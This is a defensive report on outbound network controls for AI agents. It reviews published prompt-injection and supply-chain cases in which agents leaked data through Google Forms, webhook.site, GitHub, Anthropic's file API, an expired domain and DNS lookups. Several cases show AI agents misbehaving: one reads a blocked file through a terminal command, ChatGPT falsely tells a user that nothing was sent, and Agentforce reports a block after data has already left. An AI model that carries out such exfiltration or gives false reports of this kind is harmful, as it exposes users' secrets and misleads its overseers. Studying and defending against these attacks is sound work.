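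In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar recommends that companies block or flag agents' requests to new domains and to domains that no filtering service has categorised. McKerchar works for Sophos, which sells network security products, and calls this a cheap filter that needs no separate settings for each agent. McKerchar suggests logging such requests first to learn what is normal, then adding alerts.

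The rule helps most just after a domain is registered, when blocklists are least likely to include it. Lim and colleagues measured a median of 16.3 days between registration and listing for domains registered for phishing, so a filter that refused all domains for their first 30 days would have blocked more than half of these until they were listed. It would work equally well against a collection server, since it needs only the registration date.

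The rule would mostly block legitimate domains. If the filter checked 1,000 typical new domains from 2025, about 200 would belong to criminals on Rose and Aaron's higher estimate, so the rule would block about four legitimate domains for every malicious one. The legitimate ones could include the domains of a new restaurant, a conference or a company that has just changed its name.

Infoblox, the protective DNS vendor, had similar results. Rose and Aaron report that the company saw 100.8 million domains for the first time in 2025 and classified 25.1% of them as malicious or suspicious. It left about three-quarters unflagged, even though it has a commercial interest in a high figure and "suspicious" is a looser category than "malicious". Its data also includes domains with country endings such as .uk, which Interisle's count leaves out.

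These are shares of domains, not of the requests an agent makes. An agent that reads software documentation may go weeks without needing a domain less than a month old, while one that follows local events may need several a day. An operator can first run the rule in logging mode, as McKerchar suggests, to measure how often its agent needs new domains.

The filter also needs a domain's age, which can be hard to find. Lim and colleagues found dates for only 62.4% of their phishing domains in the official registration records. Adding archives of domain lists, DNS traffic and encryption certificates raised this to 76.3%. An operator has to either block all domains of unknown age, which would stop more legitimate sites, or allow them, which would let through any malicious ones.

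### Aged and hijacked domains

Some criminals leave a domain unused for months because security systems trust older domains more. Between June and December 2025, blocklists first added 2.32 million domains that were registered in 2024, so even the youngest was about five months old by then. Some of these may have been active earlier without anyone noticing, but a rule that blocks domains for their first 30 days would have stopped blocking all of them months before any blocklist added them.

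A mass purchase of .bond domains shows how a malicious domain can outlast a 30-day rule before blocklists add it. In November and December 2025, the registrar GMO sold more than a million of these domains, almost all with machine-generated names, at about $0.75 each. Rose and Aaron saw blocklists begin to add them faster in late March 2026. A 30-day rule would have stopped blocking the last of them by the end of January, so for about two months, many domains that later turned out to be malicious would have passed both controls.

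Hijacked domains are harder still for an age rule to catch. If an attacker breaks into a dentist's website and uses it to receive data, the domain may be ten years old with no record of abuse. Strutt and Piscitello report that Interisle classifies about a quarter of phishing domains as hijacked. Nobody has measured the equivalent share for servers that collect data from agents. A blocklist might eventually add the dentist's site, but only if somebody noticed the break-in.

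An age rule is therefore most useful against an attacker who registers a domain and uses it immediately, as happened in the best-documented recent theft from AI software.

### LiteLLM: a domain less than a day old

LiteLLM is a popular package that lets programs use language models from different companies. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP took over the maintainer's account on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, and published two malicious versions. The code collected passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets from the machine it ran on and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, according to a security advisory from Openwall (2026). The project's real domain is `litellm.ai`.

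The attacker registered `litellm.cloud` on 23 March at 16:32 UTC, according to the registration record examined in OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Hijacks LiteLLM's PyPI Package* (2026). Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives the same date. By about 13:53 UTC the next day, people had publicly reported the malicious package, and more than 50 automated accounts were posting comments to bury the reports. Both the domain and the package were publicly known less than 22 hours after the domain was registered.

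Researchers shared the address quickly. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* credits Rami McCarthy with naming it publicly within hours of identifying the target. URLert (2026), a small reputation service, labelled the domain high-risk when it was about a day old, but its notice already described the theft. After the attack became public, Trend Micro advised companies to block the domain.

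No published record shows that any blocklist included the domain before the disclosure. One might have, since some services flag names that imitate well-known brands. Researchers could check dated copies of the main lists, but nobody appears to have published such a check. The available evidence suggests that blocklist maintainers learned of the domain because people found the malicious package and read its code.

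That knowledge still had some value because the package also installed a program that kept contacting a second domain, `checkmarx.zone`, for commands. Blocking both domains could stop further theft from machines that still had the malware, but their owners also had to replace every password and key that might have leaked.

An age rule or an allowlist would have blocked `litellm.cloud` from the start, the latter because no operator had a reason to approve the domain. Either control would have had to cover software installation as well as the agent's later work. One person discovered the malicious code after installing Nanobot, an agent that depends on LiteLLM, and the second malicious version ran whenever Python started. In a service such as Codex's cloud version, that second version could have run during setup, when the network is open and stored secrets are still present.

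### postmark-mcp: a domain the agent never contacted

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In September 2025 someone published a package called postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send email through Postmark accounts. It imitated a genuine Postmark tool but had no connection with the company. Postmark says the developer built trust over 15 versions and then added code that secretly copied emails to an outside address.

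ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, only two days later. The new version added one line that blind-copied each email, which could include password reset links, to an address at `giftshop.club`. Other recipients can't see a blind copy, so neither they nor the user had an obvious reason to report the domain.

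Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, blames the habit of giving unfamiliar tools full permission to act and letting assistants use them without review. The Stack reports that the package's developer owned `giftshop.club`. The public account of the theft doesn't include the domain's age at the time, so it is unknown whether an age rule would have classed it as new. Nobody appears to have published a check of whether any blocklist listed the domain.

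A network filter around the agent would probably have missed the theft in any case. According to PowerDMARC, which sells email security, the package used the customer's valid access keys to send the messages through Postmark's authorised servers. The agent's machine connected to Postmark, which then delivered the copy. The machine had no need to look up `giftshop.club`, so even a blocklist that included the domain would have had no connection to block.

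The same list could have worked if Postmark or the customer's software had checked each recipient's domain against it before sending the message. A rule that let the agent email only approved recipients would have blocked the copy even if nobody knew that `giftshop.club` was malicious.

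## Do attackers need a domain of their own?

The postmark-mcp thief needed a domain to receive the copied emails, but attackers often do not. If a trusted website lets strangers open accounts, create forms or store files, an attacker can collect the data there. The attacker then does not need the kind of redirect OpenAI worried about, which could lead an agent from a trusted site to a hostile one.

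Researchers demonstrated leaks of this sort, or through gaps in the rules, in products from Superhuman, Anthropic, Google, Salesforce and Atlassian between September 2025 and the summer of 2026. In August 2025, criminals used GitHub in the same way to steal passwords and keys from users of Nx, a programming tool.

### Several services under one domain

Superhuman makes an email app with an AI assistant that can search and summarise a user's inbox. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a demonstration in which instructions hidden in one email made the assistant leak others when the user asked for a summary of recent mail. The user didn't need to open the hostile email. The assistant leaked the data through the address of an image in its reply.

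Superhuman had a content security policy (CSP) to prevent this, but the policy permitted `docs.google.com`, which also hosts Google Forms. Anyone can create a Google Form, and it accepts answers as part of a web address. When the browser requested the supposed image, it submitted the emails to the researchers' form. One reply leaked the full text of several emails, and another leaked parts of more than 40.

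Protective DNS could not have blocked the attacker's form without also blocking every other document on `docs.google.com`. A blocklist of full web addresses could include the form's address once somebody reported it, but the attacker could create another form for free.

PromptArmor reported the problem on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released its first patch on Tuesday. It fixed further problems on 11 January 2026, the day before the researchers published.

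PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes the same route in OpenAI's Codex. When asked to sort a user's email, Codex produced an image that submitted messages to a Google form. The researchers told OpenAI in April 2026, three months after the Superhuman case became public, and OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Each company maintains its own rules, so a fix in one product doesn't protect another company's.

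### Services that store what strangers send

Antigravity is Google's code editor, in which agents write software and can test it in a browser. In November 2025, the browser tool's default allowlist included `webhook.site`, a service that gives anyone a web address and displays every request that arrives there. Developers use it to check what their programs send, but an attacker can use it to collect stolen data without setting up a server.

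PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a demonstration in which an online programming guide contained hidden instructions. The agent gathered cloud access keys and pieces of private code, then opened a `webhook.site` address that contained them. The demonstration required the browser tool to be on but otherwise used the recommended settings, which let the agent decide when to ask for human review. Antigravity also encourages users to run several agents in the background, so nobody may be watching when one of them opens a strange address.

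PromptArmor did not report the flaw privately because Google had already acknowledged the risk. Willison noted that Google's bug-report page listed data leaks through prompt injection as a known issue that the company was working to fix. Neither PromptArmor nor Willison mentions a correction to the default list. Users could remove `webhook.site` from the list themselves, but that would have left open three other routes the researchers found, which didn't need the browser tool.

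Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a much shorter list of allowed domains. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, that blocks connections to almost all domains. One exception was `api.anthropic.com`, through which customers' programs use Anthropic's models. That domain also accepts file uploads, and each upload includes an API key, a secret code that identifies a customer. The file is stored in that customer's account.

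Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that hidden instructions in a document could supply an attacker's key. Cowork then uploaded a confidential loan document to the researchers' account without asking the user. The upload went to a genuine service at its genuine domain.

The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting injections, leaked customer records by the same route. Newer models may refuse such instructions more often, but the network rule would still let the upload through whenever a model followed them.

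Anthropic already knew about this opening. Johann Rehberger had found it in Claude's tool for running code and reported it on 25 October 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as outside the scope of its bug programme, then said five days later that this had been a mistake. Each upload could send up to 30 megabytes to a stranger's account, even though the setting was called "Package managers only" and a user could easily assume that it let Claude contact only sources of software.

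Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk after the Cowork demonstration and began updating the virtual machine. Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files* dates a partial fix to mid-February, but it is a personal blog post and gives little detail.

### The Nx theft

Developers install Nx, a tool for building software projects, about six million times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of several Nx packages. These versions were available for four hours, according to *S1ngularity*, the Nx project's own account of the attack (Strumpflohner, 2025).

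The malware ran as soon as a developer installed the package. It collected passwords, access keys and other secrets, then uploaded them to public GitHub repositories, which are project folders that anyone can read. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity*, the malware created these repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. A network filter would have recorded a routine connection from a developer's machine to GitHub.

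Many victims probably had no outbound filter, so the theft does not prove that GitHub helped the attackers get past one. But a blocklist would have permitted GitHub, and the ready-made allowlists for the cloud versions of Codex and Claude Code also permit it.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests why the attackers made this choice. They appear to have used `webhook.site` earlier to steal the publishing token, but that service stores only 100 records for an anonymous user, too few for a mass theft. Neither service required them to buy a domain or run a server, either of which might have helped investigators trace them.

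The theft had two large waves. After the first, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Two security companies counted the damage separately, Wiz in the report just described and GitGuardian in GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025):

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | More than 1,700 users and 2,000 verified secrets | 2,349 secrets in 1,079 repositories |
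| Second wave | More than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts | 10,767 private repositories |

The counts for the first wave are compatible, since Wiz counted users and GitGuardian counted repositories where it found a secret. The gap in the second wave is harder to explain, but GitGuardian records events on GitHub as they happen, so it may have caught repositories that disappeared before Wiz could count them. GitGuardian also found 82,901 secrets in the newly public repositories, and 11,168 of those secrets still worked. In a smaller third wave, the attackers used two accounts to publish more than 500 repositories from a single organisation.

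Compromised agents played only a small part in this, and ordinary code stole most of the secrets. If a victim had command-line versions of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q installed, the malware started them with their safety prompts turned off and told them to search for valuable files. Wiz estimates that this produced stolen data in fewer than a quarter of cases, and found fewer than 100 working secrets in the 20,000 files taken this way. GitGuardian found that only 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the requested list of files. The models refused some requests, and Gemini's default restriction to its working folder stopped almost a quarter of its runs. The case is therefore better evidence about where thieves send data than about how they take over agents.

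GitHub began removing the repositories on 27 August, but by then anyone could have copied them. Nearly 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after the removal. The share fell to about 5% only when GitHub cancelled the tokens in bulk. Wiz contacted more than 50 affected organisations, and most had not known they were victims.

Nx now publishes without a stored token and requires a person to approve each release. This makes another poisoned version of Nx less likely, but it does not limit what other packages could send to GitHub.

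### A trusted domain that anyone could buy

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and companies can use its Agentforce platform to build agents that work with those records. They can also put a Salesforce form on their websites for potential customers to fill in. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) reports that the security company Noma hid instructions in an entry to such a form. When an employee asked the agent about the entry, the agent looked up sensitive details of other potential customers and put them in the address of an image.

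Salesforce's Content Security Policy allowed images only from listed domains. One of these, `my-salesforce-cms.com`, had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The policy compares domain names and cannot check who owns them, so the browser sent the data to Noma's server.

The image policy had at least one weak entry besides the expired domain. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a repost of Noma's report on a security forum, includes the full policy. The policy lists 22 domains and wildcards, several of them apparently for development or government versions of the messaging service Slack. It also lists the wildcard `*.amazonaws.com`, which PromptArmor warns against and which an audit looking only for expired domains would have left in place.

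A blocklist would probably not have helped, because the domain had a plausible name and its new owner had not yet abused it. A rule against new domains might have worked, depending on how it measured age. Buying a lapsed domain normally creates a new registration date, so a filter that used this date would have treated the domain as new. A filter that used the first recorded DNS request would probably have treated it as old.

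Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and bought the domain back. On 8 September, it began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its AI agents, as TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* describes. The new rule stops an agent from generating or calling links to domains an administrator has not approved, so it acts before a reply reaches the browser. Unlike the image policy, it also covers ordinary links. Administrators have to add every outside domain their agents need to the list, or those agents may stop working properly.

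### Tools outside the rule

Atlassian makes Jira, which teams use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. Its agent, Rovo, works with both. An administrator can turn off Rovo's web search for a whole organisation and might reasonably expect this to keep the agent off the web.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* found that the switch removed the search function but left the tool that opens web addresses. In the demonstration, hidden instructions in an uploaded file made Rovo send Jira tickets and Confluence documents to the researchers' own website. A user who later reopened the conversation saw only suggested changes to the tickets.

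These researchers did use their own domain, and an allowlist that covered the tool would have blocked it. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displays images from outside sites, which provided a second way to leak data. It notified Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and published more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

Superhuman had a similar gap. Its CSP limited which images a browser could load in its email app, but the assistant's web search could open any address, so an attacker who used the search tool would not have needed Google Forms. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and page fetching also bypass its network controls. Anthropic documents this, but an administrator with a strict domain list could easily miss it. The alliance recommends turning web search off unless the work requires it.

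The same thing can happen with files. Antigravity's default settings barred the agent from opening files that a developer had excluded from the shared code. These files often contain passwords. When its file reader blocked one, the agent read it with a terminal command instead.

Operators can look for such gaps without knowing of a specific attack. After they turn on a restriction, they can ask the agent to use each of its tools in turn to contact a server they control, then check the server's log. If a request arrives, the restriction does not cover the tool that sent it.

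### Rules narrower than a domain

A rule for one of these services can specify more than the domain. It can permit only certain paths, which are the parts of an address after the domain. It can also limit the agent to GET requests, which normally fetch information without submitting any, or require the agent to use its own customer's account. The table applies each rule to the routes above. Its entries are inferences from the published reports, not test results.

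| Route | Certain paths only | GET requests only | Customer's own account only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Forms (Superhuman, Codex) | Blocks it if the rule leaves out forms | No effect | No effect |
| Anthropic's API (Cowork) | Blocks it if the rule leaves out file uploads | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| `webhook.site` (Antigravity) | Blocks it if the rule lists only the developer's own address | No effect | No effect |
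| GitHub (Nx) | Blocks it if the rule leaves out creating repositories | Blocks it | No effect |
| Expired domain (ForcedLeak) | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Rules that permit only certain URL paths do well in the table, but someone has to know which paths the agent needs for its work. Superhuman could have permitted Google Docs but not Google Forms. An agent that can also edit documents needs a stricter rule that permits only specific documents, because anyone can create a Google document and share it.

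Limiting requests to GET works when the service clearly separates reading from writing. For example, PromptArmor warns that an agent allowed to reach npm, the main source of JavaScript packages, could publish stolen data there as a new package. A GET-only rule lets the agent download packages but not publish them. The agent could still put data in a download URL, but the attacker normally could not read npm's logs. The rule fails with Google Forms and `webhook.site` because both show the attacker what arrived in a GET request.

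The most direct fix for the Cowork flaw is to check which account each request uses. Embrace The Red proposes that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A proxy can enforce this by keeping the customer's key outside the sandbox. It removes any key the agent supplied from each outgoing request and adds the customer's own. A stolen file would then go to the customer's account, where the attacker cannot open it. Anthropic runs both the sandbox and the service, so it could also have its servers reject requests from the sandbox that carry another account's key.

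The same protection would not have stopped the Nx theft, because the malware put the stolen data in a new public repository under the victim's own account. A developer can instead give an agent a GitHub token that works for a single existing repository, so the agent cannot create another. Anthropic's GitHub proxy for Claude Code's cloud sessions applies a similar limit.

Most of these rules need more than a hostname filter. The path, request type and key are inside the encrypted connection, so the operator has to decrypt the traffic at a proxy or check each request in the agent's own software. A CSP can include paths because the browser knows the full address, though browsers ignore the path after a redirect. A simpler option for images, recommended in PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk*, is for administrators to block them even from domains approved for links, unless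 the images are needed.

None of the three rules helps with an expired domain, because the new owner controls every path and account on it. The operator has to know who owns each listed domain and when its registration runs out. These checks have to continue after an administrator adds the domain, since Salesforce presumably had a good reason to trust `my-salesforce-cms.com` when it was added. A company that retires a domain should first delete it from every list its products use, and keep paying for the registration until old versions of those lists are gone.

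During an audit, operators should also check whether anyone still needs the entry. An operator who doesn't test webhooks doesn't need `webhook.site`, and deleting the entry is easier than writing a safe rule for it.

### How typical these cases are

Researchers publish attacks that get past a control and seldom write about failed attempts, so published cases make allowlists look weaker than they are. PromptArmor produced four of the five main demonstrations and Noma the other, and both companies sell protection for AI systems. None of the five reports describes a criminal using the flaw. An operator cannot use these cases to estimate what share of attacks an allowlist would stop.

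Some details in the same reports support the use of allowlists. Noma considered the expired domain essential and wrote that the leak would have been impossible without a way past the CSP. Rehberger had to search Claude's short allowlist for an entry he could use. An attacker facing only a blocklist can skip that work and register a new domain, as the LiteLLM thieves did.

The objection is weaker as a defence of blocklists. One example is enough to show that a blocklist cannot stop a leak through Google or GitHub, because the reason it fails there applies to every popular service that accepts content from strangers. Also, the Nx attackers chose GitHub, and they were trying to steal as much as possible, not looking for a flaw to publish as researchers might.

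The flaws also recurred. Google Forms received leaked emails from two companies' products, and Anthropic released Cowork with a flaw that Rehberger had reported less than three months earlier. `webhook.site` is on Antigravity's default allowlist and also appeared in the Nx theft. These cases suggest that people who write allowlists often make the same few mistakes, but they don't show how many lists are free of those mistakes.

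Researchers could get a fairer estimate by checking every entry on a widely used list, such as the roughly 130 that Claude Code permits in the cloud, to see whether an outsider could receive data there. They would have to report the safe entries as well as the unsafe ones. Unlike an estimate based on attacks, the result would not depend on which flaws somebody had already found.

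## Can data leave through DNS when web traffic is filtered?

If an allowlist restricts connections but not DNS lookups, a compromised agent can leak data even when every entry on the list is safe. The agent can put the data in a lookup for an attacker's domain, and whoever runs that domain can read it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported leaks of this kind in AI products from Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI, and possibly in one from Salesforce.

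### How a lookup carries a message

A program sends its lookup to a resolver, a server that finds addresses for many users. Most companies and internet providers run one. If the resolver has a stored answer to the same question, it returns that; otherwise it asks a series of other servers, each of which refers it to one lower in the hierarchy, until it reaches the server responsible for the domain (Sadeghi Jahromi, Abdou and van Oorschot, *A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution*, 2025). The domain's owner controls that last server or pays a company to run it.

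Suppose an agent follows hidden instructions to look up a name made of a private word followed by `attacker.example`. No resolver has a stored answer for that name, so the query goes to the attacker's server with the private word in it. The attacker gets the word even if the server replies that the name does not exist, and the agent never opens a web connection. A single name holds only a short piece of text, but an agent can make many lookups.

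Resolvers typically send the full name to every server they query. A privacy measure called query name minimisation sends the higher servers only the part they need, but it doesn't stop data from leaking this way, because the attacker's server needs the full name to answer.

DNS queries bypass a web proxy because programs send them to a resolver. The domain reaches the proxy only if a web request follows. Blocking connections to outside DNS servers is also not enough, because the agent can send the query to the company's approved internal resolver, which forwards it outside the network.

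### Code tools that left DNS open

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for AI agents, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. AWS advertised its Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, tested this claim by having the sandbox try to contact a server that the researchers controlled. The command appeared to fail, but the server had received the DNS lookup.

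The researchers then copied test files of customer records and access keys out of S3, AWS's storage service. They also sent commands in the DNS replies, which gave them remote control of the sandbox. How much an attacker could take depended on the permissions the customer had given the tool. The default role in AWS's starter kit could read every file store in the customer's account and every secret the customer kept in AWS's password manager, far more than most data analysis requires.

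BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS released a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November, and in December it decided to correct the documentation instead. AWS said Sandbox mode needed DNS to reach S3 and recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the route in April.

A DNS resolver that answered only for S3's names would have been enough for the purpose AWS gave, so the sandbox didn't need to be able to look up every name on the internet.

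VPC mode lets customers control DNS, but they have to set up the controls. BeyondTrust lists a DNS firewall among the parts this mode requires. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, a personal blog post, Gebala reports that VPC mode still leaked DNS after the security company Palo Alto Networks published separate research on the tool in April 2026. Customers who choose this stricter mode should therefore test it.

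The environment where ChatGPT runs code to analyse data had a similar gap. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that OpenAI described this environment as unable to make direct outbound requests, and that direct connections failed but DNS lookups still worked.

The researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the researchers' server received the patient's name and ChatGPT's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. A custom version normally has to show the user what it wants to send to an outside service, and where, before sending it, but the DNS lookups did not trigger this step.

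OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than a month before the findings became public.

The Claude Code case is older and involved a permission rule rather than a sandbox. Claude Code asked the user before running most shell commands, but it ran some that Anthropic considered safe without asking, including network diagnostic tools that look up any domain they are given. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how hidden instructions in a source file could use such a tool to leak an access key without the user's approval. Rehberger, who found the flaw, reported it on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it by 6 June.

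*CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". The people who wrote that list may have considered what each command does to the user's computer but overlooked what it sends out.

Rehberger also noticed that Claude refused to contact well-known domains that security testers use, but accepted an ordinary domain of his own. This caution had the same weakness as a blocklist, because it depended on recognising the destination.

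### SalesBleed

In September 2026 the security company Zenity Labs published a set of flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce under the name SalesBleed. Like ForcedLeak, the attack began with hidden instructions in a public enquiry form. It leaked company names and deal sizes, and the employee who asked the agent to process the entry didn't have to click anything.

Salesforce's list of trusted addresses, which the company began enforcing after ForcedLeak, should have prevented this. But Antipov (2026) reports in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the check misread certain domain endings and character sequences. Even after the request had left, Agentforce could tell the employee that a security policy had blocked the content.

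Published accounts differ on how the data travelled. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, writes that the attack used DNS-based techniques to get past the list. Antipov does not mention DNS and instead describes two ordinary web routes, an image that the employee's browser loaded and a link preview that Slack fetched. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, describes the same two routes and adds that public sources record no real attacks.

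The accounts are compatible if the data was in the domain part of the address. The browser or Slack would have to look up the domain before making a web request, so the data would leave through DNS first. If the data was elsewhere in the address, SalesBleed was a web leak like those in Superhuman and Codex. This uncertainty makes SalesBleed weaker evidence about DNS than the AWS and OpenAI cases.

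The lookups would also have come from the employee's browser or from Slack's servers. A resolver that filtered only the agent's queries would have missed both, and the employer could not have filtered Slack's lookups at all. Salesforce fixed the leak in August by repairing the check on the agent's output. A related flaw let the agent post phishing messages in Slack without asking the user, and the researchers confirmed the last fix on 21 September.

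### A default-deny design with the same gap

An operator can write a strict allowlist and leave DNS open on purpose. Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, sets out a template for running agents on Kubernetes. The design assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent, and it blocks all outbound traffic by default. Its sample policy then permits three destinations:

- the cluster's DNS server, which resolves names for every program in the cluster
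- the gateway that checks the agent's tool calls
- one address for the AI model

The DNS rule contains the pattern `*`, which matches every name. The filter watches lookups to get each service's current IP address from the DNS replies, but it needs these addresses only for approved services.

Under this policy, a compromised agent that looked up a name under an attacker's domain could not connect to the address it received. But by then, the cluster's DNS server would normally have passed the query to the attacker's server. Narasimha gives no advice on limiting which names the agent can look up. The paper's list of remaining risks includes data that reaches the model's provider, but not data that leaves through DNS.

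The template is less clear about the sandboxes where agents run code. Narasimha writes that they typically have no external network access, so stolen results cannot leave. But the paper also lists cluster DNS among the destinations that agents and sandboxes are allowed to reach. The cluster's DNS server is internal, so an operator could follow both instructions and still let data leave through DNS.

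The operator can correct this with a small change, replacing `*` with the model's exact domain name and the internal names the agent needs. The sample policy's connection rule already gives the model's exact domain name, so the two rules would only have to match.

Narasimha also keeps passwords and keys in separate tool servers, where the agent never sees them. This reduces what a DNS leak could contain, though the agent can still read logs and other private text. The paper reports no tests of the design. An operator who builds it should check whether DNS lookups, as well as web requests, can reach a domain the operator controls. In BeyondTrust's test the command failed, so anyone who checked only for a connection would have wrongly concluded that data could not leave.

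### Closing the route

The most complete defence is to give the agent no DNS access. Its software instead sends each hostname to the egress proxy, which looks up the name only if it is on the allowlist. If the proxy looked up the name before checking the allowlist, any data encoded in the name would leave before the proxy refused the connection.

Claude Code's optional sandbox follows this order, but its protection still depends on the proxy working correctly. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that researcher Aonan Guan found two ways around the network sandbox. Guan says an attacker could have combined one with prompt injection to steal data, and that Anthropic fixed it without an announcement.

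Some programs can't use a proxy and need ordinary DNS. For these, the operator can provide a resolver that answers queries only for approved names and refuses all others without forwarding them. The operator also has to block access to every other resolver, or the agent can query a different one.

Exact names are safer than wildcards for DNS too. If the resolver accepts every name under an approved domain, the agent can still put private text in a subdomain, and the lookup sends that text to whoever runs the domain's DNS. That may be a trusted company today, but the owner can change, as it did when Noma bought an expired Salesforce domain.

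Both methods stop an agent from reaching an attacker's domain through DNS if the agent cannot bypass them and the operator trusts the owner of every domain on the list. They work well for an agent that needs only a few known services.

A research agent has to look up domain names that nobody could list in advance, but its operator can still separate browsing from running code. The tool that fetches pages can use DNS outside the sandbox and load only addresses already public on the web. That restriction covers the whole address, including the domain, so the agent can't put private data in a made-up name. The code sandbox can then run without DNS. This would have blocked the kind of leak Check Point Research found, which came from ChatGPT's code environment and not its search tool.

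### Limiting how much gets out

When an agent must have open DNS, the operator can at least measure how much information its lookups could contain. *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2013) does this with data compression.

Their software logs each client's lookups under each domain, including the names, the record types requested and the timing. It then compresses the log without losing any information. Repetitive logs shrink a great deal, so 500 lookups of `museum.example` at regular intervals compress to a tiny size, while lookups of 500 different names that contain pieces of a contract stay large. When the compressed size exceeds a limit, the software alerts an analyst.

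The limit works because there are fewer than 2^(n+1) possible compressed records of at most n bits, and each decompresses to only one original record. A client that stays within the limit can therefore choose among fewer than 2^(n+1) different messages, so it can send less than n + 1 bits of information. This holds however the attacker encodes the data in the names, record types or timing, so the defender doesn't need to recognise any particular technique.

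Paxson and colleagues tested the method on 230 billion lookups from real networks and found 59 confirmed cases of hidden communication. On company networks where they could tell individual computers apart, a limit of 4 kilobytes a day led to an average of one or two investigations a week. That figure measures analysts' workload, not the false-alarm rate. Some alerts come from legitimate software. For example, security tools may put a file's fingerprint in a lookup to check whether the file is dangerous.

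A low limit catches smaller leaks but creates more work. The 4 kilobytes could hold about 4,000 characters of plain text, or 100 access keys of 40 characters each. The limit also applies to each domain separately, so an operator would need a second limit on the total from each sandbox. An agent that does one narrow job probably makes fewer and more regular lookups than an office worker's laptop, so a much lower limit might be practical.

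Later work has concentrated on slow leaks. Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai (2019) argue in *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration over the DNS Protocol* that methods for finding large transfers are not effective against small ones. Their system collects the lookups for each domain over a long period, compares the pattern with normal traffic and blocks domains that look unusual. It can reveal malware that sends a few card numbers an hour for weeks.

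A compromised agent may send too little data to produce a pattern. The patient's name and assessment in Check Point Research's demonstration might fit in 500 characters, an eighth of the 4-kilobyte limit, and a single password could fit in one lookup. Ordinary malware has usually had to send the original data, but an agent can summarise a long document first, so the attacker can learn the important part from very little traffic.

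Detection also tends to come late. Sadeghi Jahromi and colleagues cite one review that found real-time detection difficult and another that found encrypted DNS hinders the usual methods. An operator can avoid the encryption problem by requiring agents to use the company's resolver, which can read the encrypted queries they send it. The delay is harder to solve, because an alert about one short message arrives after the message has gone. Volume limits and anomaly detection therefore reduce leaks through DNS but don't prevent them all.

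### What a blocklist resolver adds

Unlike a blocklist in a web proxy, a protective DNS service can block this route. Once the service lists `attacker.example`, the block also covers every name under that domain, so the agent can't evade it by using a new name for each piece of data. The service must refuse the query before passing it on. Some DNS servers can finish the lookup before applying the block, in which case the attacker still receives the data even though the agent gets no answer.

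The service still has to know the domain, which doesn't need a website that a crawler could find. Handling lookups for many customers may help the provider detect it. If hundreds of compromised agents look up long, unusual names under the same domain, the provider could notice the pattern and list the domain without waiting for a victim's report.

A single password sent to a domain that no other customer has looked up would show no such pattern. If the agent needs only three services, a resolver that answers only for those three names would stop the leak even if no one had identified the attacker's domain.

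## Can inspection of the content catch what destination filters miss?

A filter that permits github.com or docs.google.com allows uploads to an attacker's account there as well as to the user's own. Data loss prevention (DLP) software checks what the agent sends, so in principle it can stop a customer list or an access key from leaving, even to an approved domain.

Data loss prevention (DLP) software is in effect a blocklist of content. A company can list its own passwords, customer records and contracts, which gives it an advantage over the maintainers of domain blocklists. DLP works if the company has described the data in advance and the data leaves in a form that the software recognises.

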